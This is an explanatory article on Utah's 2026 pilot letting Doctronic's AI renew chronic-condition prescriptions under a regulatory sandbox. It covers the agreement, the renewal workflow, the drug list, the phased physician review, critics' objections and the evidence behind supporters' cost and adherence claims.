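# Expert warnings about AI errors in Utah's Doctronic prescription renewal pilot

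## How Utah's prescription renewal pilot works

In January 2026, Utah announced that an artificial intelligence system could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, a task that American law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that Matt Pavelle and the surgeon Adam Oskowitz founded in 2023. The company already ran a free medical chatbot and sold video visits with doctors. Utah suspended some of its rules so that Doctronic could try the service for a year under state supervision. State officials described the program as the first of its kind in the country. Doctors' groups and a consumer watchdog objected, and much of the dispute is about when a human doctor reviews the AI's decisions and which drugs the AI can renew.

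### What a renewal is

A prescription lets a pharmacy supply a drug a set number of times, and each supply after the first is a refill. Once the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal, a new authorization to keep supplying the same drug. The pilot covers renewals, though journalists and Doctronic itself often use "refill" for both. Unlike a refill, which relies on a decision a clinician has already made, a renewal requires a new one.

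State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, as AP News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and the law firm Quarles noted in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that licensing rules assume the license holder is a person. The restriction also has a clinical reason, since a renewal gives someone the chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, told Utah's Medical Licensing Board that the decision may require reviewing new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses, other medicines, side effects, and whether the patient has been taking the drug.

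### The sandbox and the waiver

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in May 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox. In remarks reprinted by Deseret News, Zach Boyd, the office's director, said the state can "temporarily relax laws and kind of let the business community experiment".

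The pilot runs under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the company, the office and the agency that enforces the rule in question. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the contract to set out the limits on use, the safeguards and what the company must tell consumers. The company must still follow every law that the contract does not expressly waive, and the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Taking part does not constitute an endorsement by the state, and FindLaw's copy of *Regulatory mitigation agreements* shows that this provision was already in force when Doctronic signed. Before Doctronic, the office had made such agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health service, and Dentacor, a mobile dental provider. By October 2026, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, also had pilots, according to *Utah's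 AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Doctronic approached Utah with the idea partly because Oskowitz thought the state had the "most mature AI sandbox", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's proposal became a schedule to the contract, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. All the parties signed the contract, though its heading still included the word "draft". In the proposal, Doctronic argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without patient contact or after a standard set of questions, and that software could do the same work safely.

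The waiver agreement permits Doctronic's AI to authorize a Utah pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. The Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates the state's health professions, agrees not to pursue this as unlawful conduct. It also relaxes the telehealth rules for the AI, including the duty to give patients their medical records. Each renewal still carries a clinician's name, and the division agrees not to discipline that clinician as long as they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Harmed patients keep whatever legal remedies they had against the company.

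Boyd and Pavelle signed the agreement on 23 October 2025. Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, signed last, on 24 October, and the twelve months ran from that day. The service went live for patients in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). The state announced it about three weeks later, on 6 January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Later accounts confuse these dates. For example, a letter of 20 April from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dated the agreement to 6 January.

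### One request from start to finish

A patient starts by clicking a button on Doctronic's website. Before the AI handles the request, the company must disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use the patient's data, and tell the patient how to complain to the Office of AI Policy. The patient must acknowledge this to continue. The site then checks that the patient is in Utah, and the patient names the drug and picks a pharmacy in the state.

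Next, the patient uploads a photo ID and a selfie to verify their identity. The protocol calls for an outside firm that meets a federal standard for proving identity remotely. The patient also photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares the name on it with the verified identity. If the software cannot match them, the request stops and the patient gets an email address for technical support.

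Doctronic then queries Surescripts, a US network that supplies prescription and dispensing records, to catch outdated labels. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Surescripts cannot supply a full clinical history, and the protocol does not include a check of the patient's electronic health record, where a provider keeps diagnoses, test results and visit notes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state was still considering in May 2026 whether to require that check.

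The medical questioning follows. The agreement divides it into eight parts:

1. the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and route;
2. the condition it treats;
3. whether it is still working;
4. new side effects or other changes in how the patient responds to it;
5. all other medicines and supplements, to find harmful interactions;
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for;
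7. allergies;
8. symptoms linked to the drug or to the condition.

Much of the process depends on what the patient types. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) explains that the system checks those answers for interactions, allergies and contraindications (conditions, test results or other drugs that make a medicine unsafe for a particular patient) using First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. The eight headings are public, but the rules behind them are not. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, pointed out that Doctronic had not disclosed which specific clinical factors the system evaluates.

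If the AI finds no problems, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply and the order goes to the pharmacy. It cannot start a new drug or change the treatment. It escalates cases to a human clinician if they fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists, who must be able to see that a renewal came from an AI, can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The patient's own doctor gets no alert. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that it is up to the patient to tell the doctor, although Doctronic reports the renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can pick it up. The company limits consecutive renewals so that patients have to see a clinician from time to time.

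At launch, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal. The fee covered verifying the patient's identity and retrieving records, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Healthesystems described a process in which patients paid before answering the health questions, and so before they knew whether their prescription would be renewed. By July 2026, Doctronic listed the renewal as free, though patients still paid separately for the drug.

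Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* describes an Axios reporter's attempt to use the service in Salt Lake City. The system denied the reporter's request for a drug that normally qualified and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor, which patients in that position could get free with a code. The reporter then declined the prescription, having refilled it recently. Axios gave no reason for the denial. A Surescripts query would likely reveal a recent refill, so the denial may well have been correct, but a single request shows little beyond the fact that the transfer to a doctor worked that day.

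### The drug list

The AI may renew only the drugs on a fixed list, called the formulary. Doctronic's clinical team wrote the list, independent pharmacists reviewed it and the state approved it. Journalists have reported that it contains 190 or 191 drugs, but the version attached to the agreement has 192 entries, some of which are combinations of two or three ingredients.

| Class | Entries | Examples |
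|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | albuterol, prednisone, ibuprofen |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | lisinopril, atorvastatin |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | contraceptive pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | latanoprost |
| Men's health | 7 | tamsulosin, sildenafil |
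| Anticoagulant and antiplatelet | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel |

The pilot's drug list includes acetaminophen and nine anti-inflammatory painkillers, among them ibuprofen, celecoxib and ketorolac, but no opioids. Several January reports wrongly said that the program excluded pain drugs. Axios wrote "painkillers", and Medical Economics wrote "pain medications". *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) and Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication* listed drugs for pain management among the exclusions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* described the exclusions more accurately as "narcotics, stimulants, injectables and antibiotics used for short-term illness".

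Even that version describes the company's choices more than the contract's terms. The agreement expressly excludes only controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse. Other drugs are excluded only because they are not on the list of drugs that can be renewed. This leaves it unclear whether injectables are excluded, since the list gives no dosage forms. For example, it includes medroxyprogesterone under contraception, and patients who use the drug for that purpose normally receive it by injection. Medical Economics also reported that drugs needing regular laboratory monitoring are excluded. That is hard to reconcile with the listing of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust by blood test, and with a questionnaire that asks about surveillance tests. The state later removed one drug and clarified the process for certain others, according to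 *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board.

### Three phases of review

The AI may do more on its own in each phase of the pilot. In Phase One, which under the agreement covers the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every AI-generated renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but afterwards, when the patient may already have the drug. In Phase Three, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

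The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report at each stage. In Phase One these include the AI's approval rate and its concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewing physician agrees with the AI. The agreement sets no threshold for any of these measures, so on paper the pilot advances based on patient count alone. Steinagel and Boyd described a stricter requirement in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter of 21 April. They wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two can begin, but they did not define consistent safety.

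Press coverage in January gave a different threshold. Axios, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nolan, Medical Economics and Becker's Hospital Review (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*) all reported versions of the same rule. Fierce Healthcare gave the threshold as the first 250 refills overall, and Drug Topics (2026) gave it as the first 250 requests.

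With nine classes, the per-class rule would require doctors to review 2,250 renewals before the AI worked alone in every class, while the contract requires review for only 250 patients. The difference matters most for the small classes. Only five entries on the list are anticoagulant or antiplatelet drugs, so under a count by patient, the AI could leave Phase One after doctors had checked very few renewals of those drugs, or none. A count by class would keep them under review until doctors had checked 250. The agreement lets the office's director amend the protocol in writing, so Doctronic may have followed a stricter rule than the one it signed. Steinagel and Boyd gave no count by patient or by class in their April letter, so it does not settle which rule applied.

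In Phase One of the pilot, a licensed practitioner had to authorize every prescription request. The pilot was still in this phase about three months after launch, according to an update on the state's pilot page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In data that the state released later, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, and all of the cases went to a physician, as ACDIS reported in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Several articles in January had wrongly suggested that no doctor was involved. Nolan's article opened with an AI prescribing to patients in Utah, "no doctor required", Gizmodo began with "The doctor won't see you now", and Politico wrote "No human involved" in *Artificial intelligence begins prescribing medications in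 Utah*.

The state contributed to the confusion. Its press release called the system "autonomous" and "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills", and omitted the phases. Doctronic's page for patients, first published in February and updated in July, said that a physician need not approve each renewal, which describes Phases Two and Three. In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) still ran under a headline about renewal "without a doctor". However, Nolan and Becker's both mentioned the review of early renewals further down in their coverage. The contract Utah had signed in October also already provided for the later phases, in which a patient could collect a drug before any doctor had looked at the decision.

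## What doctors, pharmacists and patient-safety advocates warned in January 2026

Objections came within hours of the state's announcement. Politico's report of 6 January quoted a statement from John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA). Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen also issued a statement that day. By 9 January, Whyte had also spoken to Fortune, and Michelle McOmber, chief executive of the Utah Medical Association, had given an interview to The Salt Lake Tribune.

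None of these critics could cite results from the pilot, because it had been live for about three weeks and the state had published no data. Even after some three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had drawn no firm conclusions. Supporters were also making predictions in January. Their main figure, a 99.2 percent match between the AI's treatment plans and those of physicians, came from 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. More formal criticism followed once the pilot had been running for months. It came in April from the Utah Medical Licensing Board and from Bressman (2026), *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, and in June from the American College of Physicians.

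### The American Medical Association

In a brief statement to Politico, Whyte praised AI's potential in medicine but warned that "without physician input it also poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike". He gave a fuller argument to Fortune, where Nolan presented his remarks alongside the company's 99.2 percent figure.

"Accuracy claims do not replace clinical judgment," Whyte told her. In his view, medicine also requires context and accountability, and a physician is the person qualified to check an AI's output against what they know of the patient. He also challenged the word "routine", which is central to the state's case, saying that even routine care requires "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all".

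That point makes an overall accuracy score less meaningful. Most renewals are uneventful, so a doctor and an AI will both approve them, which raises the rate of agreement. The review exists to catch the few patients whose drug no longer suits them, and a system could miss many of them and still score well. For example, a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the formulary, may have had a dry cough for weeks and blame a cold, although the drug is well known to cause such coughs. A doctor who hears the cough during a visit can ask about it. Doctronic's questionnaire covers side effects and recent changes in health, so it could also catch the cough, but only if the patient thinks it is worth mentioning.

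Whyte's comparison favors doctors most when the doctor sees the patient. Doctronic says renewals often involve no patient contact. A doctor working through requests between appointments wouldn't hear a patient's cough either. Whyte didn't address this in remarks published that week. To show that the AI lowers the standard of care, the AMA would have to compare it with how doctors handle renewals in practice, including when they are rushed.

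He also argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm when many people use a system. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of people in Utah could use theirs in its first year. Scale is also a concern for a reason Whyte did not give. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, but a gap in one system's rules would affect every patient whose case the rules failed to cover.

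The AMA did not oppose AI in medicine generally. Whyte told Nolan that it could help physicians with administrative work and decisions, as long as physicians "remain responsible for clinical decisions". On 15 January he published an article titled *AI Alone Isn't Enough*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, cites the article and summarizes the AMA's complaint as a lack of full clinical context and accountability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the AMA had also warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

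Whyte objected to decisions made "without appropriate physician oversight". The pilot was still in Phase One, so his warning applied to the later phases the agreement allowed, and it fits Phase Three's sampling better than Phase Two. He did not say whether a review would count as appropriate oversight if the patient might already have the drug.

### The Utah Medical Association

In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026), McOmber asked how an AI could make up for the medical history that a doctor takes, and how it would identify a prescription that a doctor had meant as a temporary trial.

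The question about trials points to a gap in the protocol. Neither a pill bottle nor a Surescripts record reliably shows what the doctor planned to do next, and none of the eight headings in the agreement's questionnaire covers how long the treatment was supposed to last. Prednisone, a steroid that doctors often prescribe for days or weeks, is on the formulary. A patient who remembers that the course was meant to be short may say so, but one who feels better on the drug could answer every question honestly and still get a renewal that the original doctor never intended.

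McOmber also worried about patients who do not know all the drugs they take. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the newspaper that the company checks a shared database connected to about 95 percent of pharmacies. Such a database can show prescriptions that a patient forgets, but it is much less help with painkillers and supplements bought off the shelf, which the AI has no record of unless the patient lists them.

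She said AI could be helpful as a connection "just between A.I. and the pharmacy", but she was concerned about it deciding on the renewal because she thought a physician or other provider should make that decision.

Both medical associations represent doctors, and the waiver loosened doctors' control over prescribing, so the associations had an interest in the outcome. Their financial interest in renewals is mixed. Mello (2026) pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that prescribers are not paid for renewals that patients request by email. A practice does lose money, however, when the patient would otherwise have come in for a visit. The merit of McOmber's question about temporary trials depends on the protocol, not on who asks it.

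### Public Citizen

Steinbrook, a physician, directs Public Citizen's Health Research Group. In the organization's *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice*, he wrote that AI should not be refilling prescriptions autonomously. Doctronic calls its product "your private and personal AI doctor", and Steinbrook argued that the term "AI doctor" misleads consumers because software is not a licensed professional. He also objected to the company's use of "medical-grade AI".

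The label matters because patients may rely on it when deciding how much to trust a renewal. Someone who believes a kind of doctor has assessed them has less reason to call their own doctor. The disclosure that the agreement requires addresses part of this problem, but in August, Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026) reported that the company was still describing itself as "the world's #1 AI doctor".

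Steinbrook also wrote that decisions AI makes under human supervision are "in practice decisions made by AI most of the time", because clinicians will tend to approve whatever the computer recommends. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first and found no problems with the last fifty has little reason to check the next one closely. Steinbrook appealed to "data and common sense" but cited no particular study in the statement.

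Whyte wanted a physician to validate the AI's output, but Steinbrook expected that physician to approve nearly all of it. If Steinbrook is right, Whyte's remedy would protect patients much less than it seems to. The same problem could affect Phase One, in which the state relied on doctors' reviews both to protect patients and to measure the AI's performance. Reviewers who approve by habit would show high concordance with the AI even if it performed badly. The state could test for this by mixing unsafe test renewals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers caught.

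He ended by demanding that federal regulators act. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, had declined to comment on the program, saying it fell outside its remit, according to Dinsmore.

### Two specific failures

Axios and Becker's Hospital Review also reported two ways that unnamed critics thought the system might fail.

One fear was that the AI would miss clinical signs or drug interactions that a physician would notice. Given a complete list of a patient's medicines, a program can check every pair against a database, without skipping the check under time pressure. State officials presented this screening as one of the platform's benefits. It is much harder for the AI to detect signs that a doctor would find by looking at or examining a patient, since it has only the records and what the patient tells it.

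The other fear was that people with substance use disorders would manipulate the system to get drugs that a doctor would probably refuse. This is the weakest of the January warnings about the pilot, because the pilot excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and ADHD stimulants, and checks identities and prescriptions. A smaller risk remains because people also misuse some uncontrolled drugs. The fear would be more justified if Utah added controlled drugs or let the AI start new treatments.

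Ordinary manipulation by patients seems more likely. Patients who want their usual pills without an appointment have a reason to leave out a symptom, and someone referred to a doctor on the first attempt could try again with different answers unless the company watches for it. Patients can also mislead doctors, but a doctor who knows them has a better chance of noticing.

### Pharmacists and their regulators

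In January, Nolan, Axios, KSL, Medical Economics and The Salt Lake Tribune quoted no practicing pharmacist or medication-safety organization, although a pharmacist must decide whether to fill each renewal. Mello refers to objections from physician and pharmacist associations that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", but her abstract does not name the associations.

The exception was Al Carter of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members are the state agencies that license pharmacists and pharmacies. AiNews, in a summary of the launch, says he was the one who raised the problem the pilot creates for regulators.

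That month, the law firm Quarles described problems that could arise if a patient tries to fill an AI renewal outside Utah. Utah can suspend its own rules but not those of other states, so the out-of-state pharmacy would have to work out whether the prescription is valid. Quarles asked whether some states would respond by requiring a live, licensed human to issue every prescription. The firm also raised the pharmacist's own responsibility for judging a prescription before dispensing it. Most of these questions are hypothetical for now because the pilot sends renewals only to pharmacies in Utah. They become pressing when a patient moves or transfers a prescription, or when another state copies the program.

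Not all later statements from the pharmacy world were hostile. Awesome Capital (2026) reported that by April the National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacies, was taking a "wait and see" approach. The association saw promise for pharmacy workflow but noted the sensitivity of health data and the low tolerance for risk. That same month, Nau told the trade magazine Drug Topics that he hoped medical and pharmacy boards in other states would help write the rules before any similar launch.

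### Three claims

Critics made three separate claims in January. The first is that the AI will miss contraindications or other warning signs and renew drugs for patients who should no longer take them. The second is that no one is properly accountable for its decisions. The third is that the pilot sets a precedent for giving AI more authority over medical care.

| Speaker | Missed contraindications | Missing accountability | Precedent |
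|---|---|---|---|
| John Whyte, American Medical Association | AI cannot tell when a routine case has stopped being routine | Physicians must stay responsible for clinical decisions | Not raised |
| Michelle McOmber, Utah Medical Association | Incomplete histories, temporary trials, forgotten drugs | The decision belongs to a provider | Not raised |
| Robert Steinbrook, Public Citizen | Implied, with no clinical example | Human oversight will be a formality | A "dangerous first step" |
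| Al Carter, National Association of Boards of Pharmacy | Not raised | A problem for regulators | Not raised |
| Unnamed critics | Missed signs and interactions, manipulation by patients | Not raised | Not raised |

The entries cover only what these speakers told the press, or published, in the first days after the announcement.

The speakers had different views of accountability. Whyte wanted a physician to answer for each decision, while Steinbrook doubted that a physician's approval would mean much. Nolan reported that Doctronic replied by citing a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. Insurance can compensate a patient after an error, but there is still no person who made the decision and whose license is at stake.

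Only Steinbrook made the argument about precedent, calling the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice" in January. Public Citizen did not use the phrase "dangerous precedent" until its summer newsletters. Supporters largely agreed with Steinbrook about where the pilot might lead, but they welcomed that prospect. State officials said they wanted the pilot to become a national model. One of Doctronic's founders expected about a dozen more states to follow in 2026, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026), and the founders told Nolan that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics.

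### Objections to autonomy and objections to the design

Utah could resolve some of these complaints by changing the protocol, but others would remain as long as the AI made the decision. McOmber raised both kinds. If Doctronic checked each patient's electronic health record, the AI would have much of the history she said it lacked, and Doctronic could add a question about whether the doctor had meant the drug as a trial. Neither change would address her broader objection that a provider should decide.

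Whyte objected more on principle. He would accept AI as an aid, so a permanent version of Phase One might meet his demand for oversight, but a better questionnaire would not. Steinbrook ruled out autonomous renewal whatever the safeguards, and his doubts about human reviewers suggest that a permanent Phase One would not satisfy him either. The company could, however, quickly resolve his complaint about the "AI doctor" label. The unnamed critics worried about performance, and a more careful system could in principle address their fears, as could the guardrails that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians found missing. Managed Healthcare Executive reported the academy's "significant concerns" in March.

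Public debate tended to focus on the AI's autonomy and neglect the other objections. A 21 January commentary in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), by a writer who had spent four years deploying AI at UC San Diego Health, introduced the doctors' side with the complaints that AI was making a provider's decisions and that it posed "serious risks" without physician input. Data from the pilot can show whether the AI overlooks drug interactions or renews drugs meant for a short trial, but not whether a licensed person should make the decision even if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

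## The case for the pilot: cost, access and adherence

Supporters of the pilot worried that patients who run out of refills and cannot get a renewal in time will stop taking drugs they still need. Utah and Doctronic argued that slow renewals reduce adherence, meaning that fewer patients take their medicines as prescribed. Missed doses make some people ill, and treating them is expensive, so faster renewals should save lives and money. Each step of this argument is plausible, but the national figures that supporters quote cover every reason people miss doses, and by Doctronic's own estimate most missed doses are due to something other than renewals. The results released so far cover only the AI's decisions and how many people used it, so the effect on adherence and cost is unknown.

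### What the state and Doctronic promised

Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's Department of Commerce, told Nolan she hoped the pilot would show where AI could responsibly handle "low-risk interactions in medicine", lowering costs and improving access. State officials also said it would relieve overstretched doctors in rural areas. The department said in its January press release that the project aimed to show that AI could improve adherence, prevent avoidable hospital visits and reduce spending.

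State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, said in the same release that Utah was using it to help "lower prescription drug prices". This pilot seems unlikely to do that, since a renewal doesn't change what the pharmacy charges.

In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company had argued that the current renewal process hurts nearly everyone involved. According to the proposal, patients miss doses, and doctors lose time to renewal requests and to treating complications that the drugs would have prevented. Pharmacists discover at the counter that a prescription has expired and have to chase the doctor's office while other orders wait. Insurers and the state pay for the resulting illness.

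Doctronic's *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* (2026) gives the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks. The patient skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Nolan that the process, from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy, "almost always takes less than 30 minutes". In August he told Fierce Healthcare that the system suits older people with several chronic conditions because it checks for interactions between their drugs at every renewal.

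### A test or a promotion

Zach Boyd of the Office of AI Policy made a more cautious case. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state was interested in refills as a public health problem and as a way to use the health care workforce efficiently. He told Fierce Healthcare that the goal was "a robust evidentiary case" for the best way to do this kind of work, and that nobody could legally gather that evidence in Utah without the sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence.

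On this view, the state can allow a trial before it knows whether AI renewals save money, as long as there is a reasonable prospect of benefit and enough safeguards. That is a sound argument for a pilot, but the January press release went further. It announced a "groundbreaking partnership" and said the effort aimed to demonstrate benefits that nobody had yet measured. In their April letter to the licensing board, Boyd and Mark Steinagel wrote that the Utah Department of Commerce does not promote any private company.

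The same letter describes each agreement as "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices". The agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so "controlled" here can only mean supervised. Without a comparison group, the state can learn how often doctors agree with the AI, but it will struggle to show that the AI led patients to take more of their prescribed medicine.

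### Supporters outside the company

Matthew Allen, a medical student from Cedar City, Utah, wrote *Utah's willingness to test AI in health care, rather than fear it*, a 21 January commentary in The Salt Lake Tribune. He accepted that the medical associations' concerns had merit but argued that the associations were defending a system that already fails too many patients. He wrote that critics seemed to compare the AI with a well-rested doctor who knows the patient's whole history, whereas many patients face long waits and brief visits. He called low-risk renewals "low-hanging fruit" for reducing missed doses.

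Allen quoted Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, where Oskowitz is a vascular surgeon. Wachter noted that ibuprofen once required a prescription and that patients already get drugs for obesity or hair loss after cursory online consultations with doctors they have never met. He doubted that bypassing the physician was riskier than that, if the AI tool had undergone "rigorous assessment and certification".

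Doctronic's tool had not met that condition in January, and the pilot was supposed to be a large part of the assessment. The ibuprofen comparison is also weaker than it looks for most of the formulary. Regulators let pharmacies sell low-dose ibuprofen freely after deciding that people could use it safely without a doctor, and they have made no such decision about apixaban or lisinopril.

N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, gave the pilot a more qualified endorsement in comments to Managed Healthcare Executive. He didn't consider renewing prescriptions an especially risky or even impressive task for AI, and he welcomed anything that kept people from stopping long-term medicines because they couldn't get an appointment. But he would be less pleased if AI became the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients kept longer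 visits with a doctor.

### Where the national figures come from

Supporters used five numbers to show the size of the problem. Three of them came without a source.

| Figure | Who used it | Source given | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% of "medication activity" | Utah Department of Commerce | None | Unclear, and may include ordinary refills |
| $100 billion to $300 billion a year | Doctronic's proposal and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | A 2017 federal report and a 2014 journal article | US health spending linked to missed medicines, whatever the reason |
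| 125,000 deaths a year | Pavelle and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | The same 2014 article | US deaths linked to missed medicines, whatever the reason |
| About 30% of that problem | Pavelle | None | Failure to get a renewal, or a wider group of obstacles |
| A 26-day wait for a doctor | Doctronic | None | New-patient appointments in major cities |

The 80 percent figure is the hardest to interpret. The state wrote that renewals account for roughly 80 percent of "all medication activity" but did not define the term. The figure is believable if it means that most of what pharmacies hand out is a repeat supply, but it would then mostly count refills, which need no new decision. A patient who collects a drug every month on a year-long prescription receives one supply after a renewal and eleven as refills. Counting both together would make the task Doctronic automates look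 twelve times as common as it is for that patient.

The cost figure has a clearer origin. In its proposal, Doctronic took the range of $100 billion to $300 billion from a 2017 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave the same range and cited a 2014 article on adherence and health care costs by Iuga and McGuire. The top of the range is three times the bottom, so the figure is rough. Pavelle and Oskowitz usually quoted the low end.

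According to the memo, researchers have estimated that missed medicines are "associated with" about 125,000 deaths a year. Pavelle made a stronger claim to Fierce Healthcare, describing them as "125,000 preventable deaths". People who miss doses are often poorer or sicker to begin with, and people who take their medicines reliably also tend to look after themselves in other ways, so some of these deaths would have happened even with perfect adherence.

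The harm from a gap also varies greatly by drug. A patient who runs out of apixaban, which prevents blood clots, can be in danger within days, while someone who runs out of loratadine, an allergy pill also on the formulary, can buy more without a prescription. The national totals therefore can't be spread evenly over Doctronic's renewals.

### How much of the problem is expired prescriptions

People stop taking medicines for many reasons, including forgetfulness, side effects, cost, and deciding they don't need them. Faster renewal helps only those who wanted to continue but couldn't renew their prescription in time, so the case for the pilot depends on how many such people there are.

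Pavelle has given the only estimate, and he has described it in two ways. In March, he told Managed Healthcare Executive that the inability to get a prescription renewed "is thought to account for about 30%" of the $100 billion in avoidable costs. In August, he told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem came from "friction in the system", which could mean having no refills left, being unable to afford the medicine, or "lots of reasons".

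The two versions imply different savings. If expired prescriptions alone cause 30 percent of a $100 billion problem, perfect renewal nationwide could save up to $30 billion a year. If the 30 percent also includes people who can't pay for their drugs, the possible saving is smaller by an unknown amount. Neither article gives a source for the number. Doctronic also tells patients, without citing a source, that failing to get a renewal in time is one of the most common reasons for missed doses.

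Neither the company nor the state pointed to research showing that easier renewal improves adherence. The closest reference in the proposal is Dunham and Cheney's study of a refill intervention, but its title names patient and physician satisfaction as the outcome. Another reference covers factors linked to refill adherence, with a focus on health literacy, the ability to understand medical information. A quicker renewal would do little to improve adherence for a patient who doesn't understand why they take the drug.

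Utah has another way to prevent the gap in Doctronic's example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explained in its memo that state rules let a pharmacist supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The patient can get 30 days' worth or the quantity last supplied. That would cover the three-week wait for the person with the blood pressure pills. The rule excludes controlled drugs, as the pilot does.

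The memo used this rule to argue that Utah already accepts renewals based on limited information. But the rule also weakens the claim that patients go without treatment when a prescription lapses, at least for patients whose pharmacist knows the rule and is willing to use it. The memo has no figures on how often pharmacists use it. If they rarely do, Utah might prevent many gaps in treatment just by publicizing the rule.

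Doctors could also make renewals less frequent. According to the headline of an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's proposal, physicians can save two hours a day by writing year-long prescriptions. Patients with these prescriptions need only one renewal a year. Doctronic's AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, so a patient who relied on it would need at least four renewals a year unless they saw a clinician in between. For stable patients who have a doctor, longer prescriptions would save more work than automating short ones.

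Some pharmacies also schedule all of a patient's refills for the same day, which is called refill synchronization. This saves trips to the pharmacy but does not renew the prescriptions, so even strong evidence that it improves adherence would reveal little about the effect of faster renewals.

### Waiting times and rural access

Doctronic has better evidence of a shortage. Its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a 2024 newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. Rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents, and some counties have none. Mello and colleagues noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that provider shortages and cost can both keep patients from getting a renewal.

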